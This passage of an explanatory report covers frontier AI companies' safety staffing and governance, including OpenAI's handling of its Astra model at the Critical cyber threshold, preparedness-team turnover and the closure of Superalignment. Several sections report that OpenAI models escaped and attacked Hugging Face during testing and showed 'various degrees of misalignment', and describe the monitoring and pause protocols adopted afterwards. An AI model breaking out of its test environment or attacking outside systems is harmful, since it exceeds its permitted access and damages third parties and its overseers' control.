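The rule for the monitoring executive would exclude anyone in charge of research, which could force Anthropic to make an appointment. Kaplan was both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could keep him as Responsible Scaling Officer, but it would need someone else for the monitoring role.

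Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities appropriate resources, including "human resources", money, information and computing power. Each company decides how many staff are "appropriate", just as Anthropic decides how many are "sufficient" under its own policy, but a European regulator can ask a signatory to justify its decision.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Part of the framework must describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to carry it out. The law doesn't require companies to appoint a particular officer, form a committee or employ a set number of staff.

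SB 53 is more specific about reporting. It protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its directors and officers. Someone has to receive and investigate the reports, but a legal department could do this without a new hire. The law is also written as if companies already have employees assessing these risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

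OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, shows how law can add to a company's safety work. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework is for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. To comply, OpenAI needs people who can recognise and deal with much smaller disasters. OpenAI says it has response teams that investigate and contain incidents, and a process for deciding which ones to report to the authorities.

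The maximum penalty is much larger in the EU than in California. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was probably about $4.3 billion, so its maximum European fine in 2026 would be roughly $130 million, enough to pay for a sizeable safety team.

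### How OpenAI handled a Critical threshold

OpenAI's Astra model went through the whole process in August 2026. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. At that level, its framework required stronger security, safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, protection from a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI therefore should have had people doing much of this work before it tested Astra.

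A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra did well enough in a few days of testing that OpenAI and the experts it consulted could not rule out that it was Critical. OpenAI reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

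OpenAI didn't publish a list of the staff involved, but each step needs people with particular skills:

| Step | What OpenAI did or planned | Staff the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Ran cyber evaluations and consulted experts | People who can design the tests and judge the results |
| Decide | Treated Astra as possibly Critical | Advisory group, company leaders, board committee |
| Contain | Isolated test environments, restricted network access, better protection for the model's weights | Security and infrastructure engineers |
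| Pause | Stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new controls | Managers with authority over research teams |
| Monitor | Used automated monitors to read the model's reasoning and alert security | Engineers to build the monitors, responders to handle alerts |
| Check | Planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations | Staff to arrange access and safe test conditions |

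A rule that doesn't specify a team size can still imply a minimum. If OpenAI wanted one person available at all times to review alerts from the monitors, it would have to cover 168 hours a week. At 40 hours per person, that works out to 4.2 people, so OpenAI would need at least five, before allowing for holidays or illness. Three such posts would need at least 13 people. But OpenAI could also have software handle most alerts and call someone only for the worst, so the framework alone doesn't determine how many people are needed.

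On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. The company had first failed to rule this out only 26 days earlier, which left far too little time to approve, advertise and fill new posts. OpenAI had to rely on existing staff, contractors and outside testers. To have new staff in time, a company has to start hiring when it expects a model to reach the threshold, or when a model reaches an earlier one.

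OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused frontier training after the summer's escape, including its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

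Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August, OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, and described its measures as a way to continue developing Astra safely. Supporters could argue that the company had specified the controls by then. A stricter reader would want all work to stop until someone had shown that the controls were adequate.

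If a model could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic would need biologists and policy staff as well as engineers. In that case, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a biological attack, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting one early.

### Meeting a threshold without hiring

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research partly by its own staff. A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, within a factor of five. The other way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Progress would have doubled in speed if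 one year brought an 81-fold gain, which would normally take two years.

A doubling that came from extra staff or computing power wouldn't count. This makes the threshold hard to apply at a company whose workforce grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, because someone has to work out how much of the progress came from the extra staff.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It was uncertain, but did not think its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early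 warning threshold. If so, the company recognised this almost four months late, and any hiring plan tied to the threshold would have been late too.

Anthropic's policy lists work to accompany this threshold, including ambitious security research, thorough tests of Claude's behaviour and complete logs of the company's AI development. Anthropic plans to have AI check the logs for problems, so some of this work may need few new staff.

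For example, Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that would do at least as well as all of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system. Engineers had to build it, but the company didn't need to hire hundreds of testers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes a section in which Claude reviews part of the company's risk assessment.

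Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that outside evaluators had also begun working with Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. They add to the number of people checking its models but probably not to its headcount. The reason for not employing them is to keep them independent.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause gives a safety team of fixed size more time for each model, so it can partly substitute for hiring and takes effect much sooner.

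### Rewriting the rules

Companies can also change a rule when their staff can't meet it. Anthropic's original policy called for full evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter schedule had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It could have kept the schedule and hired more evaluators instead, though good evaluators may have been hard to find and better tests may have been worth the wait.

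In the same revision, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a broader argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that safeguards would now depend on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". The change matters for staffing because a failed test can force a company to act even when its leaders would prefer to wait.

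In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a larger commitment, its 2023 promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The revised policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead. But the revision weakened the company's commercial reason to staff its safety teams early, because a shortage of safeguards is now less likely to stop its work on new models.

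OpenAI made a similar allowance for competition in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision as a whole brought stronger requirements and clearer guidance. The newsletter article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version better organised than the old one, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how confident the company had to be in its safeguards.

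OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Financial Times had already reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework makes the advisory group responsible for the main recommendations, so OpenAI could reorganise the team beneath it without leaving that role empty.

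SB 53 does little to limit such changes. A large developer that materially changes its legally required framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the legally required one, not its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic also handles California's requirements in a separate document. Anthropic's promise to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer is in its voluntary policy. Unless the legal document repeats that promise, California's rule may not require an explanation if the board abolishes the post.

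## OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023. The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), released that December, made the team responsible for testing and monitoring models and forecasting severe risks, so that the company would have time to build safeguards. The team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that recommends safeguards.

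Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led the preparedness team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the move came days before US senators wrote to chief executive Sam Altman about safety at the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed the team day to day.

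OpenAI didn't announce Candela's departure either. He wrote on LinkedIn on 14 April 2025 that three weeks earlier, around 24 March, he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. Obsolete reported this the next day. He went on to lead recruiting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

Altman said OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness in a post on X on 27 December 2025, which CIOL reproduced. On 3 February 2026, he announced that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, from a safety team at Anthropic, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. Scandinaro no longer held the job by 18 August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

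| Period | Head of preparedness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | Uncertain |
| July 2024 to about 24 March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About eight months |
| About 24 March 2025 to 3 February 2026 | Nobody publicly named | About ten months |
| 3 February 2026 to August 2026 at the latest | Dylan Scandinaro | About six months |
| Since then | Nobody publicly named | |

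The post was vacant for longer than either Candela or Scandinaro held it. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, called Madry the previous head, which would make the vacancy even longer, at about a year and a half. But Candela's LinkedIn profile described him as "Former Head of Preparedness", and an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute this when asked about his move.

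### What the job involved

OpenAI's advertisement for a *Head of Preparedness* offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. That is 25% more than the top of the range for a loss-of-control researcher OpenAI sought a few months later.

The head would be the "directly responsible leader" for writing threat models, building tests of what models can do, and overseeing safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Threat models explain how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it by itself. The head would also keep the tests reliable when products changed quickly, and revise the framework as new risks appeared.

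The head of preparedness would contribute to release decisions but apparently not make them. The head would guide how colleagues interpreted test results and ensure that the results "directly inform launch decisions". SiliconANGLE described a broader role that included "determining when additional safeguards or deployment restrictions are required", but the framework gives that decision to others. The head would lead only a "small, high-impact team", and so would depend on other departments to build and run many of the safeguards.

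### From a test result to a decision

The 2025 framework and the advertisement together show how a test of, for example, a model's hacking ability should lead to a decision:

1. Preparedness staff write a threat model, which the Safety Advisory Group must approve. They also set a score in advance that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold.
2. They run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way around its refusals.
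3. They send the group a Capabilities Report with the scores and anything that affects how to read them.
4. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to draw out the ability.
5. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group receives a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and how well they work. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or call for stronger ones.
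6. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The head's influence is greatest in the first three steps. Suppose a model scores just below the chosen level after only a few days of testing. The head could tell the group that the score probably understates the model's ability, and the group could then order a deep dive. A less forceful head might report the score without that caveat. But the group can't delay a release by withholding its advice, because the framework allows OpenAI's leadership to decide without it.

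The 2023 framework assigned the technical work to the Preparedness team by name. The 2025 version mentions neither the team nor its head, so OpenAI could leave the post empty without breaking its own rules.

### Altman's reasons for hiring

Altman wrote that models were "starting to present some real challenges" and mentioned their effects on mental health. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* reports that he also mentioned security vulnerabilities. He wanted someone to help defenders use the models' cybersecurity skills while keeping those skills from attackers, to work out how to release biological capabilities, and to determine whether self-improving systems are safe to run.

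Cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement match the three kinds of capability that the framework tracks. Mental health falls outside the framework, which covers only catastrophic harm, and the advertisement did not mention it. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being separately.

OpenAI was under pressure over mental health at the time. Rogelberg reported that it faced several wrongful-death lawsuits, including claims that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions, and that The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis while talking to it. In October, OpenAI had said that more than a million people a week described severe distress to ChatGPT, though the figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. The lawsuits could explain why Altman raised the subject in public, but they explain the job less well, since its duties were in other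 areas.

The models' growing capability explains the timing better. In December, OpenAI warned that some upcoming models could reach its High level for cybersecurity. By the time it hired Scandinaro, it had given a new coding model that rating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. California's SB 53 took effect five days after Altman's post, but the law doesn't require a company to have a head of preparedness.

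Quartz was more sceptical, suggesting that the advertisement could mean either that the industry was maturing or that it was "hiring someone to stand closer to the blast radius". A well-paid head of preparedness without the power to stop a release could end up taking the blame for other people's decisions.

### Was the vacancy a sign of neglect?

Critics of OpenAI can cite evidence beyond the vacant post. In August 2024, before the vacancy, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. In April 2025, soon after Candela left, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without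 a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI said it had reorganised the work. A spokesperson told Obsolete that all governance was now under the Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms, and that several teams shared the work on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months. She therefore started in about mid-February, more than a month before Candela changed jobs, so OpenAI probably didn't invent the arrangement to explain his departure. Candela had also helped prepare the new framework, which OpenAI published three weeks after he moved.

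The two explanations are compatible. Agarwal's committee could decide which safeguards a model needed, but someone still had to coordinate the threat models, tests and safeguards across several teams. OpenAI implicitly admitted that shared responsibility was no longer enough when it advertised for one person to be directly responsible for all of them. Shared responsibility may have been enough in April, when OpenAI still considered its models too weak to pose severe risks, but not as they approached the High level. In that case, OpenAI was late to fill the post but had not necessarily neglected the work.

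OpenAI's internal records could help settle the question. If the company approved the vacancy in April 2025 and spent months looking for a candidate, the gap shows how hard the job was to fill. If it approved the vacancy only in December, it had chosen to do without a head until then. The staff and computing power devoted to preparedness before and during the gap would show whether the work shrank. The Safety Advisory Group's decisions would show whether the group received reports in time to affect releases, and how often the company's leaders overruled it. OpenAI has promised to document those decisions, but employees can request only a summary, and the company has not committed to publishing the full record.

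### The post since February 2026

Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and said there was little time to do the work. During his first months, OpenAI continued to rate models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. The job advertisement had made the head of preparedness responsible for the tests behind such ratings.

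The management above the head of preparedness changed in July. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff on existing teams. According to the newspaper, OpenAI called this "streamlining" before its sale of shares.

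OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Engadget that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that senior specialists run the separate subjects, but disagree about whether they still form one team. OpenAI's careers page listed a data scientist job for Preparedness in October, which gives the company's account some support, although a team can keep its name without having its own head.

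This arrangement and its justification are close to those OpenAI described in April 2025. According to CTech, the company presented the change as integrating safety more deeply into development. Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but objected that no single team now had "the whole picture". Jain can combine the specialists' findings, though as head of safety she also has other work.

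According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the July attack on Hugging Face because it underestimated what the model could do. Forecasting such risks had been one of the Preparedness team's original tasks. OpenAI does not appear to have said whose estimate was wrong, so the incident is not evidence that Scandinaro's team failed or that OpenAI removed him for it.

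The incident also revealed the limits of a process built mainly around releases, because the model attacked Hugging Face during testing, before OpenAI had to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that covers training and evaluation and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The advertisement did not give the head of preparedness this power to stop work in progress.

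The head was also responsible for revising the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, twelve days after the company first failed to rule out that level for Astra.

OpenAI took Astra through its decision process without a publicly named head of preparedness. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release shows that the process could run without the post, but it doesn't show whether the tests or advice were as good as they would have been with someone in charge of them.

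OpenAI gave up the post just before its first Critical model. If the decision had depended only on growing capability, the company should have been especially reluctant to do so then. Three specialists may be better suited to such a model than one general manager, since testing a model's hacking ability and judging its knowledge of viruses require different expertise. But OpenAI was already tracking all three subjects when it advertised for a single leader eight months earlier, so rising capability doesn't explain why it changed its mind.

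In September, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the board committee at the end of the process. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he joined because he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The committee can review release decisions and require reports from OpenAI's leaders, but only the full board can reverse a decision.

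## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend). OpenAI gave the team a four-year goal and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI closed the team ten months after announcing it.

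By the end of 2023, Superalignment was one of three safety teams. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had given up looking for a new head of trust and safety and was replacing that division. Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models, Preparedness would assess models for risks, and Superalignment would deal with future systems that surpassed people.

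OpenAI formed Superalignment largely by moving existing staff, so launching the team didn't add as many safety researchers as it might seem, and closing it didn't necessarily remove as many. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and others came from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also advertised for machine-learning experts, including people who had never worked on alignment.

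### From a forecast to a four-year deadline

OpenAI set the four-year deadline because it believed superintelligence "could arrive this decade". It published no calculation, but presumably it reasoned that a method for controlling superintelligence has to exist before superintelligence does. Four years from July 2023 ended in July 2027, two and a half years before the end of 2029. A method finished at the deadline would be ready in time if superintelligence arrived in 2028, but too late if it arrived in 2026. OpenAI said it was very uncertain about the speed of progress and had therefore chosen to focus on superintelligence, a harder target than AGI.

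The plan also relied on AI, as it improved, to do most of the labour. The team would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Leike said in an interview that people needed to align only the next generation of models, which was a much easier problem than aligning a vastly smarter system directly.

Before OpenAI could rely on the first automated researcher, the team had to do three things:

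1. Develop a way to train models on tasks that people can't easily judge, for example by having one AI system help evaluate another.
2. Check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its techniques caught the worst problems.

OpenAI therefore planned to give a small team a great deal of computing power. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, equal to about 3% of the 770 people OpenAI employed in late 2023, and it was supposed to get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The plan may also have been too optimistic about when AI could take over the research, since OpenAI later set a target of March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher, eight months after Superalignment's deadline.

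### The missing computing power

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and the team's share was always far below 20%. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but senior staff routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

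In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people overseeing superintelligence. A source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, in which case the boardroom fight can't fully explain the shortage.

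OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could not yet have broken its promise when it closed the team.

A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure may not be directly comparable with the promised 20%, which was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. For the promised amount to shrink to 2% of the total, capacity would have had to grow tenfold in ten months. If the promise meant 5% a year, growth of 2.5 times would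 have been enough, which is more plausible. But even if OpenAI kept its promise on that generous reading, the team had asked for more computing power and couldn't do some of its research without it.

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. According to Kahn, at least six other safety researchers, from several teams, had left in the preceding months.

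Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical ways of making future ones safe. This was the closest they came to giving a reason for the closure. They did not suggest that superintelligence was now further away, so the forecast that had justified the team doesn't explain why OpenAI closed it with more than three years left.

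### AGI Readiness and mission alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. According to Quartz, Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish than he had at OpenAI. The company doesn't appear to have said how many people were on the team or given any reason for closing it other than his departure.

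The team's economists joined Chatterji, and the other members moved to various teams. Some of the team's projects went to mission alignment, according to *Openai Exodus Continues Agi Readiness Advisor Miles Brundage Resigns*. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left the company soon afterwards, believing they could do more for safe AGI elsewhere now that the team was gone.

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the mission alignment team. By early February 2026, OpenAI had disbanded that team too and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", whose job was to study how AI would change the world. OpenAI confirmed the transfers to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, but doesn't appear to have explained the closure in any detail.

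Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI formed the team to communicate the company's mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, although it also checked that the company's operations fitted the mission. OpenAI could therefore lose the team without doing any less technical safety research. The team's name, however, makes it easy to mistake for a group of alignment researchers, and Ropek relied on OpenAI's description of its work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

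| Team | Period | Size at closure | Main task | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Other teams; both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | No public figure | Advising on readiness for AGI | Economists to Chatterji, others to various teams; leader left |
| Mission alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven | Explaining OpenAI's mission | Other teams; leader became chief futurist |

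The projects that moved from AGI Readiness to mission alignment had to move again within about 16 months. Even if everyone involved keeps their job, each move can delay a project, and its new managers may be less interested in it than the people who started it.

### The pause and shift of resources in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its remaining safety teams under its research leadership. They began reporting to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took on a new role as vice-president of research and safety (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). Chief research officer Mark Chen justified the change in a memo seen by WIRED, writing that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and had much less time between releases. Faster progress could equally be a reason to keep safety staff independent of the researchers they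 check.

Several senior safety staff left at around the same time. Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Saachi Jain would take over temporarily. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

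After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the research on Astra. Safety and alignment work would move to the new, more secure environments first.

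OpenAI has not said how many people or how much computing power it moved. Altman told Heath that the slowdown had shifted a significant amount of both towards alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment". That could include work very different from Superalignment's research, such as isolating test computers from the internet. These statements don't show whether OpenAI moved more people than the 25 on Superalignment, or whether the staff it moved have since returned to their old jobs.

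The only precise figure is the monitoring overhead, which is about 20% of the computing power used for the monitored work. The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 was a share of all the computing power it had secured. If a quarter of OpenAI's computing power went to running models under the new monitoring, the monitors would need 5% of the total. Unlike the two-week pause, this overhead continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring. It also grows with the amount of monitored work, so it doesn't depend on managers approving a new budget every quarter.

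The pause is strong evidence that a company can move resources faster after an incident than in response to a forecast. OpenAI found staff and computing power for safety within a few weeks in 2026, whereas in ten months Superalignment couldn't get what it had been promised. But OpenAI faced other pressures too. It cited the early evidence about Astra, and Altman told Heath that its most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and improving faster than expected. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some in the industry credited a public letter that had called for help in building a way to slow frontier AI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the letter, and both companies had endorsed it.

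The pause may also have been meant to keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without it (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Former board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period. Freedman thought that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

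OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown. That weekend, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to another September Fortune article (2026). Altman then told staff that OpenAI was open to slower development alongside other companies, but that some of those companies might not agree, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced whether its largest training run has resumed.

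### A celebrated recruit and three dismissals

On 23 July 2026, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman said he would soon start work in OpenAI's safety division. He is a professor at the University of Toronto, and Tiku reported that he is on leave. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face only two days before, so he had probably agreed to join before the public knew about it. His recruitment shows that OpenAI's safety work could still attract a leading academic while several of its leaders were leaving. It is weak evidence about the division's size, especially as Tsimerman didn't say what he would work on.

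OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by 2 October 2026, when Tech Times UK reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI said in a post on X that an investigation had found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI didn't describe the information or explain what the researchers had done with it.

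The three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, giving their own account. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced AI, and according to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

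Korbak's and OpenAI's descriptions of the complaint could both be accurate if a researcher gave METR something that OpenAI's policy didn't allow. The two accounts would still differ on whether the researchers had permission, who decides which details are sensitive, and whether OpenAI would have punished the same mistake as harshly if it had involved, for example, a supplier of office software.

OpenAI's conduct partly supports its account. It had invited METR to investigate and publish its findings, which a company determined to suppress criticism would be unlikely to do. It also had good reason to guard information about its security so soon after its own models had broken into its systems. But OpenAI has made a serious accusation, without giving details, against people whose work involved outside scrutiny. The text of the policy, METR's terms of access and the messages would help greatly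 in settling the question.

Three dismissals are a small loss if OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as Olson estimated in March. In their open letter, the three dismissed researchers were more concerned about the staff who remained. They warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had damaged a culture in which staff could speak freely and disagree about safety. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, also reported the warning of a "chilling" effect. If employees become more reluctant to raise problems, OpenAI could learn less from the same number of safety researchers. The three also asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

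### Less safety work, or the same work elsewhere

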